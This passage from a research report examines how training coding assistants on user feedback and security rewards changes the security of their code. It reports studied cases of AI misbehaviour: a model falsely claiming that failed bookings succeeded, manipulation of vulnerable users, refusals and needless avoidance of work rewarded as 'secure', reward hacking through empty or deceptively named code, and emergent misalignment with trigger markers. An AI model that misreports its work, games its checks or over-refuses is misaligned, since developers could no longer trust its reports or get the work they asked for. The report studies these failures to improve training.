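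A change of 0.13 would raise an assistant's share of insecure code from 5% to 5.7%, compared with 13% in the earlier example with a friction of 0.6. Meta's result is not an estimate for code, but it is a reason to use the calculation only to predict the direction of a change, and to measure the size separately.

### Problems with users' reactions as a reward

A year later, another team at Meta advised against using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were too easy to exploit, and used two of them only to help select training examples.

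Nie and colleagues give four reasons. They did not study coding assistants, so the right-hand column below shows what each reason might look like in one.

| What happened in chat | Possible counterpart in code |
|---|---|
| Users skipped the thumbs up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer | A question about who may run the customer search earns nothing, while the code that follows earns an acceptance |
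| Users reacted at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common | A cheerful closing summary gets the credit for work the developer hasn't inspected |
| Some uses of the chatbot attracted far more positive reactions than others | The reward model learns which projects have easily pleased developers |
| The reward model gave too much importance to the user's earlier satisfaction | A run of good suggestions raises the score of the next one, whatever it contains |

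An experiment by Nie and colleagues also challenges the calculation's assumption that training doesn't change a trait if the reward doesn't depend on it. Their model used too many emojis, so they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversations used as prompts, because a model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. Another possibility is that the reward favoured a lively tone, and the model used more emojis as part of that tone.

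Either explanation would be a concern for code. An assistant working in a file full of queries built by joining strings may copy that style, and a reward for matching the project's conventions could strengthen the habit. Hiding the query from the reward model would not prevent either effect.

Answers with a high predicted reward can also fail to please the people whose preferences the reward is supposed to represent. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live test that followed, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The main reward here came from annotators' preferences, so the failure wasn't specific to rewards based on users' reactions. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

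In a more public failure, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's account among disclosures about the risks of learning from user feedback. Nie and colleagues see the same problem in thumbs-up ratings for closing pleasantries. The withdrawn update is weaker evidence about the cause than Meta's three-way comparison, because a single release can't isolate the effect of user ratings. But it passed a leading company's release process even though flattery is much easier to spot than a vulnerability.

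### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early set of experiments on what happens when feedback plainly favours harmful answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These simulated users asked for help with bookings, personal problems, risky decisions and political questions.

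The booking task is the most similar to a coding agent's work. The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though nothing had happened. A coding agent also reports on commands that its user may not have watched it run, so a similar reward could teach it not to report a failed security check.

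In the conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. This happened even when such users made up only 2% of the total, and the model still gave everyone else proper advice. It could identify these users because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Neither remedy the researchers tried was reliable. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

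These results depend heavily on the simulated users. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and designed the feedback so that harmful answers could earn good ratings. They describe the set-up for risky decisions as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a small model can learn from bad feedback, but they don't measure how common such feedback is among real users.

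The result for the 2% is still a reason not to rely on averages alone. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's requests come from small private projects where nobody reviews the code and developers slightly prefer the joined query. Training could make joined queries common in those projects without changing the others. An evaluator who tested the assistant only on well-maintained open-source projects would miss the problem.

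### What carries over to code

Meta's training changed tone more than anything else, and chat users notice tone easily. Developers can't judge a query's security as easily, so training on acceptances should raise or lower the rate of hidden flaws much less. The closest parallel in Meta's experiment is factual accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. A reward model trained on acceptances could be similarly poor at telling a query built by joining strings from a parameterised one.

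The findings on refusals apply better to coding assistants, because developers notice refusals just as chat users do. The same goes for other secure behaviours that add a lot of friction, such as warnings and clarifying questions. Meta's results support the prediction that feedback will tend to discourage all these behaviours, at least when training doesn't reward them separately.

But the effect on clarifying questions depends on the details of the reward. The heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version, whereas Composer's reward trained it to ask too many. An engineer can't predict whether a model will learn to ask more or fewer questions just from knowing whether users like them.

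Code also provides better evidence than chat after the user's first reaction. Users usually leave a heart reaction on a chat message even if the advice turns out badly, but tests and later deletions can expose faulty code. These advantages help mostly with faults that show up in normal use.

In code, the equivalent of flattery is using an unsafe method because the developer prefers it, such as SHA-1 for passwords. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about their users between sessions. Adding insecure preferences to the memory raised the number of vulnerability types in the generated code from 31 to between 36 and 39. The models' weights didn't change, so the increase came from following stored preferences, not from training on feedback. But training on which suggestions developers accept could reward the same behavior.

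Training can make a model's code less secure even when the feedback is unrelated to security, as Wu and colleagues found with online comments that contained no code. Engineers who compare an assistant before and after training on acceptances could therefore attribute a loss of security to developers' choices when any further training would have caused it. To distinguish these causes, they could train a second model on the same suggestions with the acceptances and rejections shuffled at random. Any difference in security between the two models would then come from what developers chose.

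### Whether insecure code could affect other behaviour

A model that learns to write insecure code may also change in ways unrelated to programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on insecure code became more likely to give harmful answers to other questions, including answers that promoted anti-human views. They called this emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced it by training models on other narrow sets of examples, including examples of reward hacking. That result matters here because training on feedback can produce reward hacks, as it did with Composer.

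One control used insecure code that the user had asked for in an educational setting. This made the broader misalignment much weaker. The code was still insecure, so the spread of the behaviour must depend on the context in which the assistant supplied the code, not only on its flaws.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by changing the context but not the code. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then removed it for testing. The broader misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code. Telling the models that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a similar instruction that mentioned writing code and left out the errors did not.

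They suggest that training a model on unexplained flaws teaches it that the assistant is malicious in general. If the instruction already explains the flaws, training is less likely to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Anyone testing a coding assistant therefore can't infer much about its code from good behaviour in conversation, since these models behaved well in general and still wrote insecure programs.

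Such a spread is probably less likely with code accepted in ordinary use, which differs from the insecure-code data. Tan and colleagues describe the original examples as misaligned or deceptive within a narrow context, whereas a customer search query built by joining strings looks like an ordinary mistake. Most accepted code from a current assistant will also be free of such flaws. The training differs too, since the experiments trained models to imitate supplied examples, while a reward based on acceptance strengthens or weakens answers the model already gives.

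These differences don't guarantee safety. Accepted code lacks the context that made the educational examples less harmful, because the developer asked for a working search, not an insecure one. Training data can also cause emergent misalignment without looking malicious. Tan and colleagues produced some with answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

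Mixing in secure code may not remove the problem either. In another of their experiments, they trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples with a special marker in the user's request and 6,000 secure examples without it. The model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present. If developers accept insecure code mainly in one recognisable kind of project, any wider change in the assistant's behaviour might also appear only in that kind of project.

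A company could test this with its own records. It would train one model on accepted code that contains confirmed vulnerabilities and another on the same code with the flaws repaired, then ask both the same questions about subjects other than programming. It should ask some of the questions in a fresh conversation and some inside the kinds of projects the insecure code came from.

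## Adding a separate reward for security

Acceptances rarely contain a judgement about security, so a company that wants one in its training data has to add it. Engineers usually do this with a second reward, as Meta did for its chatbot's safety:

total reward = u + w · s

Here u is the reward from users, s is 1 if the code passes a security check and 0 if it fails, and w sets how much the check counts. The hard part for code is choosing the check, because every available check makes mistakes, and training rewards insecure code that passes.

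### Where the security judgement can come from

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Flaws that somebody has written a rule for | Low per program, but slow to start | Misses other flaws and flags harmless patterns |
| Security test | Whatever its attack inputs can trigger | Writing the attacks and running the code safely | Misses flaws that no input triggers |
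| Vulnerability reward model | Many languages and flaw types, including unfinished code | Labelled training data, then a model call per program | Confuses safe and unsafe code that look alike |
| Expert label | Anything the expert knows about, including who should have access | Minutes of skilled work per program | Misses flaws the expert doesn't recognise |

A static analyser is the easiest source of a security reward to start with. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python, compared with the 943 types of weakness in MITRE's catalogue. Starting the analyser separately for each program was far too slow, so they packed many programs into each request, which let them check thousands in under a minute. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues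 (2026) add that many analysers need code that compiles, whereas coding assistants often write single functions.

A security test runs the code instead of reading it. For the customer search, a test could put two customers in a database, search for `x' OR 'a'='a`, and fail the code if it returns anyone. This works however the model builds the query. But Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) preferred program analysis in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, because tests take a lot of work to write for each problem and cover only some behaviour. To test the permission check, the test writer would also need to know who may search the customers, which the request may not mention.

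Models can write the tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) has a testing agent write one functional test and one security test from the task description before any code exists, so the agent can't copy the code's mistakes into the expected results. In FALCON, the system Le, Jang and colleagues present in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a model writes attack scripts but doesn't have to predict the correct result. FALCON runs the scripts in a sandbox and uses fixed rules to look for signs of a successful attack, such as a planted secret in the output. The attacking model can fake a success by reading the secret itself, so FALCON also checks that the code under test caused the result. Its checks discarded about 11% of the scripts.

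A vulnerability reward model reads code and predicts whether it is safe. Wu and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters and told it which type of flaw to look for. Averaged over four benchmarks, it found 81% of the vulnerable samples, but about four in ten of its warnings were wrong. These models can also learn shortcuts, such as treating long code as dangerous. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, noticed that the vulnerable examples in two popular datasets were up to three times as long as the safe ones, so they left those data out.

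Experts can judge things the other methods can't, such as whether the shop's delivery staff should see customers' addresses. But they are much too slow to grade every answer. Each training step in Le and colleagues' experiments produced 512 programs (64 tasks with eight answers each). At nine minutes per program, roughly the time developers took for each security comparison in CodePrefBench, grading one step would take 77 hours. A company can use experts better by having them check a sample of the automatic verdicts, including some on code that passed.

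### How much weight the security check needs

Suppose insecure code earns 0.04 more from users, as in the earlier acceptance example, and a detector passes 90% of secure code and 50% of insecure code. The security term then gives secure code an average advantage of 0.4w, so it offsets the users' preference only if:

w · (0.9 − 0.5) > 0.04, or w > 0.1

In general, the weight has to exceed the users' preference for insecure code divided by the gap between the two pass rates. Le and colleagues measured these rates for several detectors on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code both works and resists attack. The last column applies the formula to their results.

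| Detector | Secure code passed | Insecure code passed | Weight needed to offset 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 82% | 66% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 50% | 28% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 reading a record of the attack | 76% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| FALCON's fixed rules | 98% | 3% | 0.04 |

The last two rows look better than they would in ordinary training, because Le and colleagues used the benchmark's own attack inputs. In ordinary training, FALCON's attacking model has to find a working attack first, and code passes if it doesn't. Still, the table is good evidence against relying on a language model to judge security just by reading the code. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged half the secure programs, and judging this way cost about 14 times as much as running FALCON's rules and asking GPT-5.2 only about the doubtful cases.

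A sufficient weight on average can still leave many flaws untouched. Suppose half of a model's answers are insecure, and the detector always catches one half of those and always misses the other. It also flags a tenth of the secure answers. With β = 0.2 and the same 0.04 advantage for insecure code, the formula for the trained policy gives these shares:

| Security weight w | Secure | Insecure, detectable | Insecure, undetectable | Flagged by the detector |
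|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 0 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 19% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 13% | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 59% | 0.3% | 40% | 0.3% |

When the security reward has a weight of 0.2, the detector flags half as much code as before training, but the share of insecure code has fallen only from 50% to 47%. At a weight of 1, the detector flags almost nothing, but four in ten answers are still insecure. Code with an undetected flaw receives the full security reward and keeps its advantage with users, so increasing the weight can't remove these flaws. Removing them requires a better detector or a model that generalises from the flaws it was penalised for.

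At a weight of exactly 0.1, secure and insecure code have equal average rewards, but the secure share stays slightly below half because the formula favours the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones with undetected flaws. An engineer should therefore set the weight somewhat above the calculated minimum.

### Adding the scores or requiring security first

Many security rewards combine a security check with tests of whether the code works. *SecureCodeRL* weights functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4. The table compares this with the reverse weighting and with a rule that counts the functionality score only if the code passes the security check.

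| Code | Function 0.6, security 0.4 | Function 0.4, security 0.6 | Security must pass first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Insecure but working | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Secure but broken | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Insecure and broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the weights gives secure code that doesn't work a higher reward than insecure code that does. A model that can't yet write a working, secure customer search would then get a higher reward for writing one that never returns any results.

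The original weights can have the same effect when combined with *SecureCodeRL*'s partial credit. Its functional score is 0.2 for code that parses (follows the language's grammar), 0.4 for code that also runs without an error, 0.6 for code that prints anything, and more for passing tests. An empty Python file parses and runs, so it could earn 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. A program that only prints a zero could earn 0.76. Both beat a working program that fails the security check completely and earns 0.6. Partial credit sensibly gives a model that fails every test some indication of progress, but programs that make no attempt at the task should not receive it.

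The paper's pilot couldn't show whether the security term helped, because it used only 20 prompts per model and Bandit found nothing insecure in any of the output. In one of the trained versions, only 15% of the programs parsed, yet the mean reward was 0.40, exactly what the security term gives for a clean result. A program that can't run shouldn't be rewarded for security just because it can't leak data.

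Requiring security first avoids rewarding either kind of failure, but its main weakness is that it is sensitive to false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags a good program, the weighted sum still gives it 0.6, while the stricter rule gives it 0. With a detector like GPT-5.2 reading the code, half of all secure working programs would get the same reward as an empty file. The stricter rule can also stall training, because many current methods train a model by comparing several answers to the same request, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if every answer gets 0.

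Setting the reward to 0 when a suggestion fails a security check causes a problem if user feedback can make the reward negative. Cursor Tab's simplified reward, for example, is −0.25 for a rejected suggestion, so a flagged suggestion would earn more than a safe one that the developer rejected. A suggestion that fails the check should therefore earn no more than the lowest reward a safe suggestion can get.

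Requiring security first seems the better choice when the detector raises few false alarms and the model often succeeds. A weighted sum does less damage when the detector is noisy, as long as broken code gets its own penalty. At first, Yao and colleagues rewarded only code quality, and their model produced empty code and comments, so they added tests to the reward and gave −1 to any program that wouldn't run.

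### Tying security to the original structure

Tests aren't available for most of what people ask a coding assistant to write. SecCoderX, the method by Wu and colleagues, does without them by comparing each new program with the answer the model gave before security training. The reward is:

format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format term is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked block. The security term is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it has 30% to 50% fewer, and −2 otherwise. The similarity term scores how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1, ignoring names.

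Suppose the original answer was the joined customer query. Repeating it earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A parameterised version of the same length, with a similarity of 0.8, earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. Empty code passes the security check, but its length score lowers the total to 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. The formula rewards a local repair and penalises deleting the code.

This reward could also penalise a necessary protection. The customer search has three lines, so a two-line permission check makes it 67% longer and lowers the length score to −2. With the same similarity of 0.8, the safer function would score 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2, less than the empty function. A percentage limit allows more added lines in longer programs, but an engineer using this reward for short completions would also need a limit in lines.

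Wu and colleagues trained three models on prompts designed to invite vulnerabilities, then tested them on CyberSecEval and CWEval. Their combined measure gives each program its functional score if it is secure and 0 if it isn't. This score rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The gains are modest, but two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered the score for all three models.

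Most of the improvement came on CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs tests, the two Qwen models improved and CodeLlama got slightly worse. Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but improved security, and the combined score rose by half a point. Anyone who can run real tests probably doesn't need to reward similarity to an old answer.

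### Rewarding the lines that matter

A single score for a whole program doesn't indicate which line made it safe. SRCode, the method in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), therefore rewards individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. A stronger teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token gets a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it also sets a penalty, which the method spreads evenly over the program. For the customer search, the bonus would go to the question mark and the separate surname value, so training would strengthen those choices directly.

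Training first on finding and repairing flaws, and then with these rewards, improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on all three security benchmarks:

| Training | Secure and working C and C++ code (CWEval) | Secure code (CodeLMSec) | Secure code (CyberSecEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Finding and repairing flaws only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
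| The same, then token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning undid part of the earlier progress, while the token-level rewards led to further improvement. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the overall gain on that benchmark is probably five tasks. Two other base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, also improved on every benchmark, and none of the three models lost general programming ability.

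The method depends on the teacher's knowledge of security, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. The fixed bonus could also outweigh the penalty for a vulnerability. If each marked token added 0.1 to the reward and a vulnerability subtracted 1 in total, eleven tokens of unnecessary checking would more than offset an SQL injection. Quan and colleagues don't report this happening, but a limit on the total bonus would prevent it.

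Localized preference optimization applies a similar idea to pairs of programs. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs with an explanation of each flaw. They first trained models to produce the explanation and the secure version. They then compared the two versions, counting only the tokens that differ:

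Δ = k · (log-probability of the secure version's differing tokens / its length − log-probability of the insecure version's differing tokens / its length)

Here k is a scaling constant, and training pushes Δ above a chosen margin. In the customer search, the function's name and the word SELECT are the same in both versions, so the comparison leaves them out. A second term trains the model to keep reproducing the rest of the secure program, which protects its general ability to write code.

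| Base model | Insecure programs: before | After first stage | After both stages | Problems solved: before | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

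The shares of insecure code are from the SecurityEval benchmark, and the programming problems are from HumanEvalX. When the second stage compared whole programs instead of only the tokens that differed, it barely improved on the first stage, so the improvement seems to come from focusing on those few tokens. Mistral, however, lost nearly all the programming ability it had gained in the first stage.

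Hasan and colleagues also removed from the training data every type of flaw that appeared in two of their test sets. StarCoder2's share of insecure code on SecurityEval still fell to 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on the full data. This is encouraging for flaws that a detector misses during training. But CodeQL and Bandit produced the final security scores as well as the feedback used to improve the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned to avoid flaws that neither tool recognises.

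### Refusals and lost function

PurpCode first teaches a model to reason through written security rules, using only examples whose answers passed automatic checks. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which CodeGuru checks security, tests check solutions to ordinary programming problems, and language models check for harmful help and needless refusals.

At first, the model learned that an answer without code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward of 1 for secure code and gave refusals 0.8. They still rewarded refusals because the model had to refuse malicious requests. On a security task, refusing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model's code has less than an 80% chance of passing. Other training tasks countered this incentive, including ordinary programming problems and security questions where refusing received no reward.

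The result was good, as a comparison with SafeCoder on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows:

| Measure | Before training | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Secure and working Python (CWEval) | 48% | 20% | 52% |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 86.8% | 23.2% | 96.8% |

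On the first measure, the two methods look equally successful, but SafeCoder's model refused most harmless requests and solved far fewer programming problems. PurpCode remained useful, but its gain was large on CodeLMSec and only four percentage points on CWEval. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, so the gain there may be a single task. A company that rewards security should therefore also reward answering harmless requests, and measure the two together.

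Quan and colleagues report that their 7B SRCode model beat the 14B PurpCode model on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, 38.5% to 25.0%. The gap was only 54.2% to 52.0% in Python, where PurpCode's security training was concentrated. Training a model on security flaws in one language may not be enough to prevent them in another.

Even a carefully targeted method needs a way to preserve working code. When Hasan and colleagues removed the training term for reproducing the rest of the program, the share of StarCoder2's code that was insecure fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 38.9% to 27.4%. They attribute the lower solve rate to models producing incoherent code or code that doesn't parse, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure.

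### Code that satisfies the check but not the need

A model can also write working code that passes the check and is still vulnerable. Suppose an analyser trusts any function called `clean` to make input safe. This version of the customer search would pass:

```python
def clean(value):
    return value.strip()

def find_customers(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + clean(surname) + "'"
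    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The new function only removes spaces from the ends of the surname, so the attack still works. The code may be more dangerous than before, because a reviewer who sees the word "clean" may stop looking for flaws.

The opposite problem is too much protection. Hasan and colleagues found that 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure programs contained issues. One round of corrections based on analysers' findings reduced this to 12.7%, and three rounds reduced it to 9.4%. But the extra rounds produced over-engineered programs, which were worse training data despite having fewer reported issues. A model trained on them wrote code that was slightly less secure and less often correct.

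Le and colleagues tested how well different security rewards work in reinforcement learning. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, weighted function and security equally, and changed only the security check. REAL is Yao and colleagues' program analysis, and SecCodePRM is Yu and colleagues' step-by-step reward model for code. The percentages are for new tasks, where the code had to pass both functional and security tests that were not used in the reward.

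| Security check used as the reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's own training reward kept rising, but performance on the separate tests eventually fell for the 3B models trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone. Engineers would expect this pattern from reward hacking, although the scores alone aren't enough to identify which tricks the models learned.

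SecCodePRM's weak result is surprising, since Yu and colleagues report that it classified 96.8% of programs correctly on a benchmark of vulnerable code and its repairs. They also used it successfully to choose among several possible continuations of a program. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it keeps pushing the model toward code that scores higher, and that code can become very different from the examples on which the detector was accurate.

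Combining checks helped only when one of them ran the code. REAL and SecCodePRM both evaluate the program's text, and together they did no better than REAL alone. Adding FALCON, which runs attacks against the code, improved either one, probably because a misleading function name doesn't affect whether an attack works. Le and colleagues developed FALCON themselves. They also reused the same attack scripts throughout training, so a model might eventually learn to resist only those attacks. They suggest generating new scripts periodically.

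FALCON's reward is 0 only when the fixed rules detect a successful attack, and 1 in every other case, including when no attack script worked properly. Le and colleagues accept missed flaws to avoid false alarms, which would teach the model to write defensive code that does less. This makes sense for training, but a reward of 1 is not evidence that a program is secure. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap when they audited three earlier methods. Static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the programs counted as secure didn't work.

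## Testing whether secure behaviour survived training

A rising training reward doesn't establish that an assistant still writes secure code, so a company has to test each new version separately before releasing it. A basic release test has five steps:

1. Freeze the model from before the feedback training, together with its system prompt, tools and sampling settings.
2. Run the frozen model and the new one on the same tasks under the same settings.
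3. Check whether each answer works and whether it is secure, and count the answers that are both.
4. Repeat the run without any mention of security in the prompts.
5. Compare the models separately for each type of flaw and each programming language.

Tools and settings can affect security as much as a new model does. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the Cursor editor on tasks from real projects, and 29% of its solutions were both working and secure. The same model scored 19.6% in Claude Code, where it often timed out. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjusting only the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, raised one model's share of secure code from 81% to 88%.

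### Counting code that works and is secure

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, built a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks covering 31 types of flaw in five languages. Each task has functional tests and security tests, and the security tests run the code on an attack input. The main score, func-sec@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k answers passes both. If a model gives n answers to a task and b of them pass both:

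func-sec@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. When k is 1, the term for each task is b/n. A second score, func@k, uses only the functional tests.

Suppose a model writes the customer search ten times. Nine versions work, and six of those also resist SQL injection. Then func@1 is 90%, func-sec@1 is 60%, and 30% of the answers work but are insecure. With three attempts, func-sec@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. The model can write the secure version, but a developer who accepts the first suggestion still gets a vulnerable search three times in ten. A release test should therefore rely mainly on k = 1.

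Like a reward for security alone, a security rate can improve because the code has stopped working. Peng and colleagues found a case of this when they tested CodeLlama-7B before and after SafeCoder's security training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working code (func@1) | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Working and secure code (func-sec@1) | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Secure share of working code | 45% | 48% |

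A slightly larger share of the working code was secure, but the model produced only about half as much code that was both working and secure. Quan and colleagues saw a similar conflict when SafeCoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's security rate on CodeLMSec from 75.9% to 87.2% but lowered its func-sec@1 on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 19.2%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training makes models avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

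Prompts can also raise the secure share of working code mainly by reducing how much code works. In BaxBench, a model writes a whole web backend, which the benchmark tests for functionality and then attacks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run on the benchmark's 28 scenarios in which 26 applications worked and 17 of those withstood the attacks. When the researchers supplied detailed security requirements, 21 applications worked and 18 of those withstood the attacks. The secure share of working applications rose from 65% to 86%, but the run produced only one more secure application and five fewer working ones.

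### How current models score

SusVibes tests agents on larger tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026) collected features that a developer had implemented with a vulnerability and later repaired. The agent must implement each feature again, and hidden tests check for the original vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of the 186 tasks both correctly and securely. About 79% of the agents' working solutions were insecure.

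Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs an extended version with 200 tasks. The table takes scores for that version from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) and Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. It also includes the BaxBench run and a CWEval result from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026).

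| Benchmark and date | System | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| BaxBench, October 2026 | Direct call to a model, no security reminder | 93% | 61% | 65% |
| SusVibes tasks, September 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| SusVibes tasks, September 2026 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
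| SusVibes tasks, April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

The benchmarks differ too much in difficulty to rank these systems against each other. BaxBench also requires an unusual format, and *SecPI* (2026) suggests this may be why some otherwise capable models do badly on it.

The security of AI-written code has improved, sometimes about as fast as its functionality, but it started far behind. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three versions each, and in every family the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first version did. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of answers that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% to 13%. Google's share barely moved, from 31% to 28%, because the share of its models' answers that worked rose almost as fast as the share that were also secure. As a proportion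 of working code, though, Google's insecure answers fell from about 45% to 30%.

These results are more encouraging than earlier ones from Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues. *Smarter, but Not Safer* found slow improvement in GPT and Claude models and none in Llama. The newest agents have improved faster. Codex gained about 14 percentage points in both function and security between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But more than half of the working patches from the best agents in September contained the flaw, even though Endor Labs had told the agents to follow security best practices.

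A functional score is a poor substitute for a security test. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored 84.9% for function, but 11.2% and 24.0% respectively for security. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 75.4% for function, but 14.0% and 20.7% for security. Cursor has trained Composer partly on users' reactions, but this gap can't show that doing so made its code less secure, because the two models differ in many other ways. The right test would compare Composer's security scores before and after that training.

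### Leaving out reminders and separating the flaws

Peng and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts asking for secure code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's func-sec@1 rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 39.6% to 36.9% as more of its code failed the functional tests. Testing with and without such a sentence helps to show whether training removed the model's ability to write secure code or only its tendency to do so unprompted. If the new model parameterises queries only when the prompt mentions security, it has kept the ability, but most developers won't ask for secure code.

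Overall security can also improve while one type of flaw becomes more common. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that code from OpenAI's newest models read beyond the end of a block of memory more often than GPT-4o's code did, even though the newer models' overall security had improved greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakest categories. In three model families, the newest flagships had replaced a plain text search with a regular expression supplied by the caller, which lets an attacker choose a pattern that takes extremely long to match. A reviewer might well consider that code more capable.

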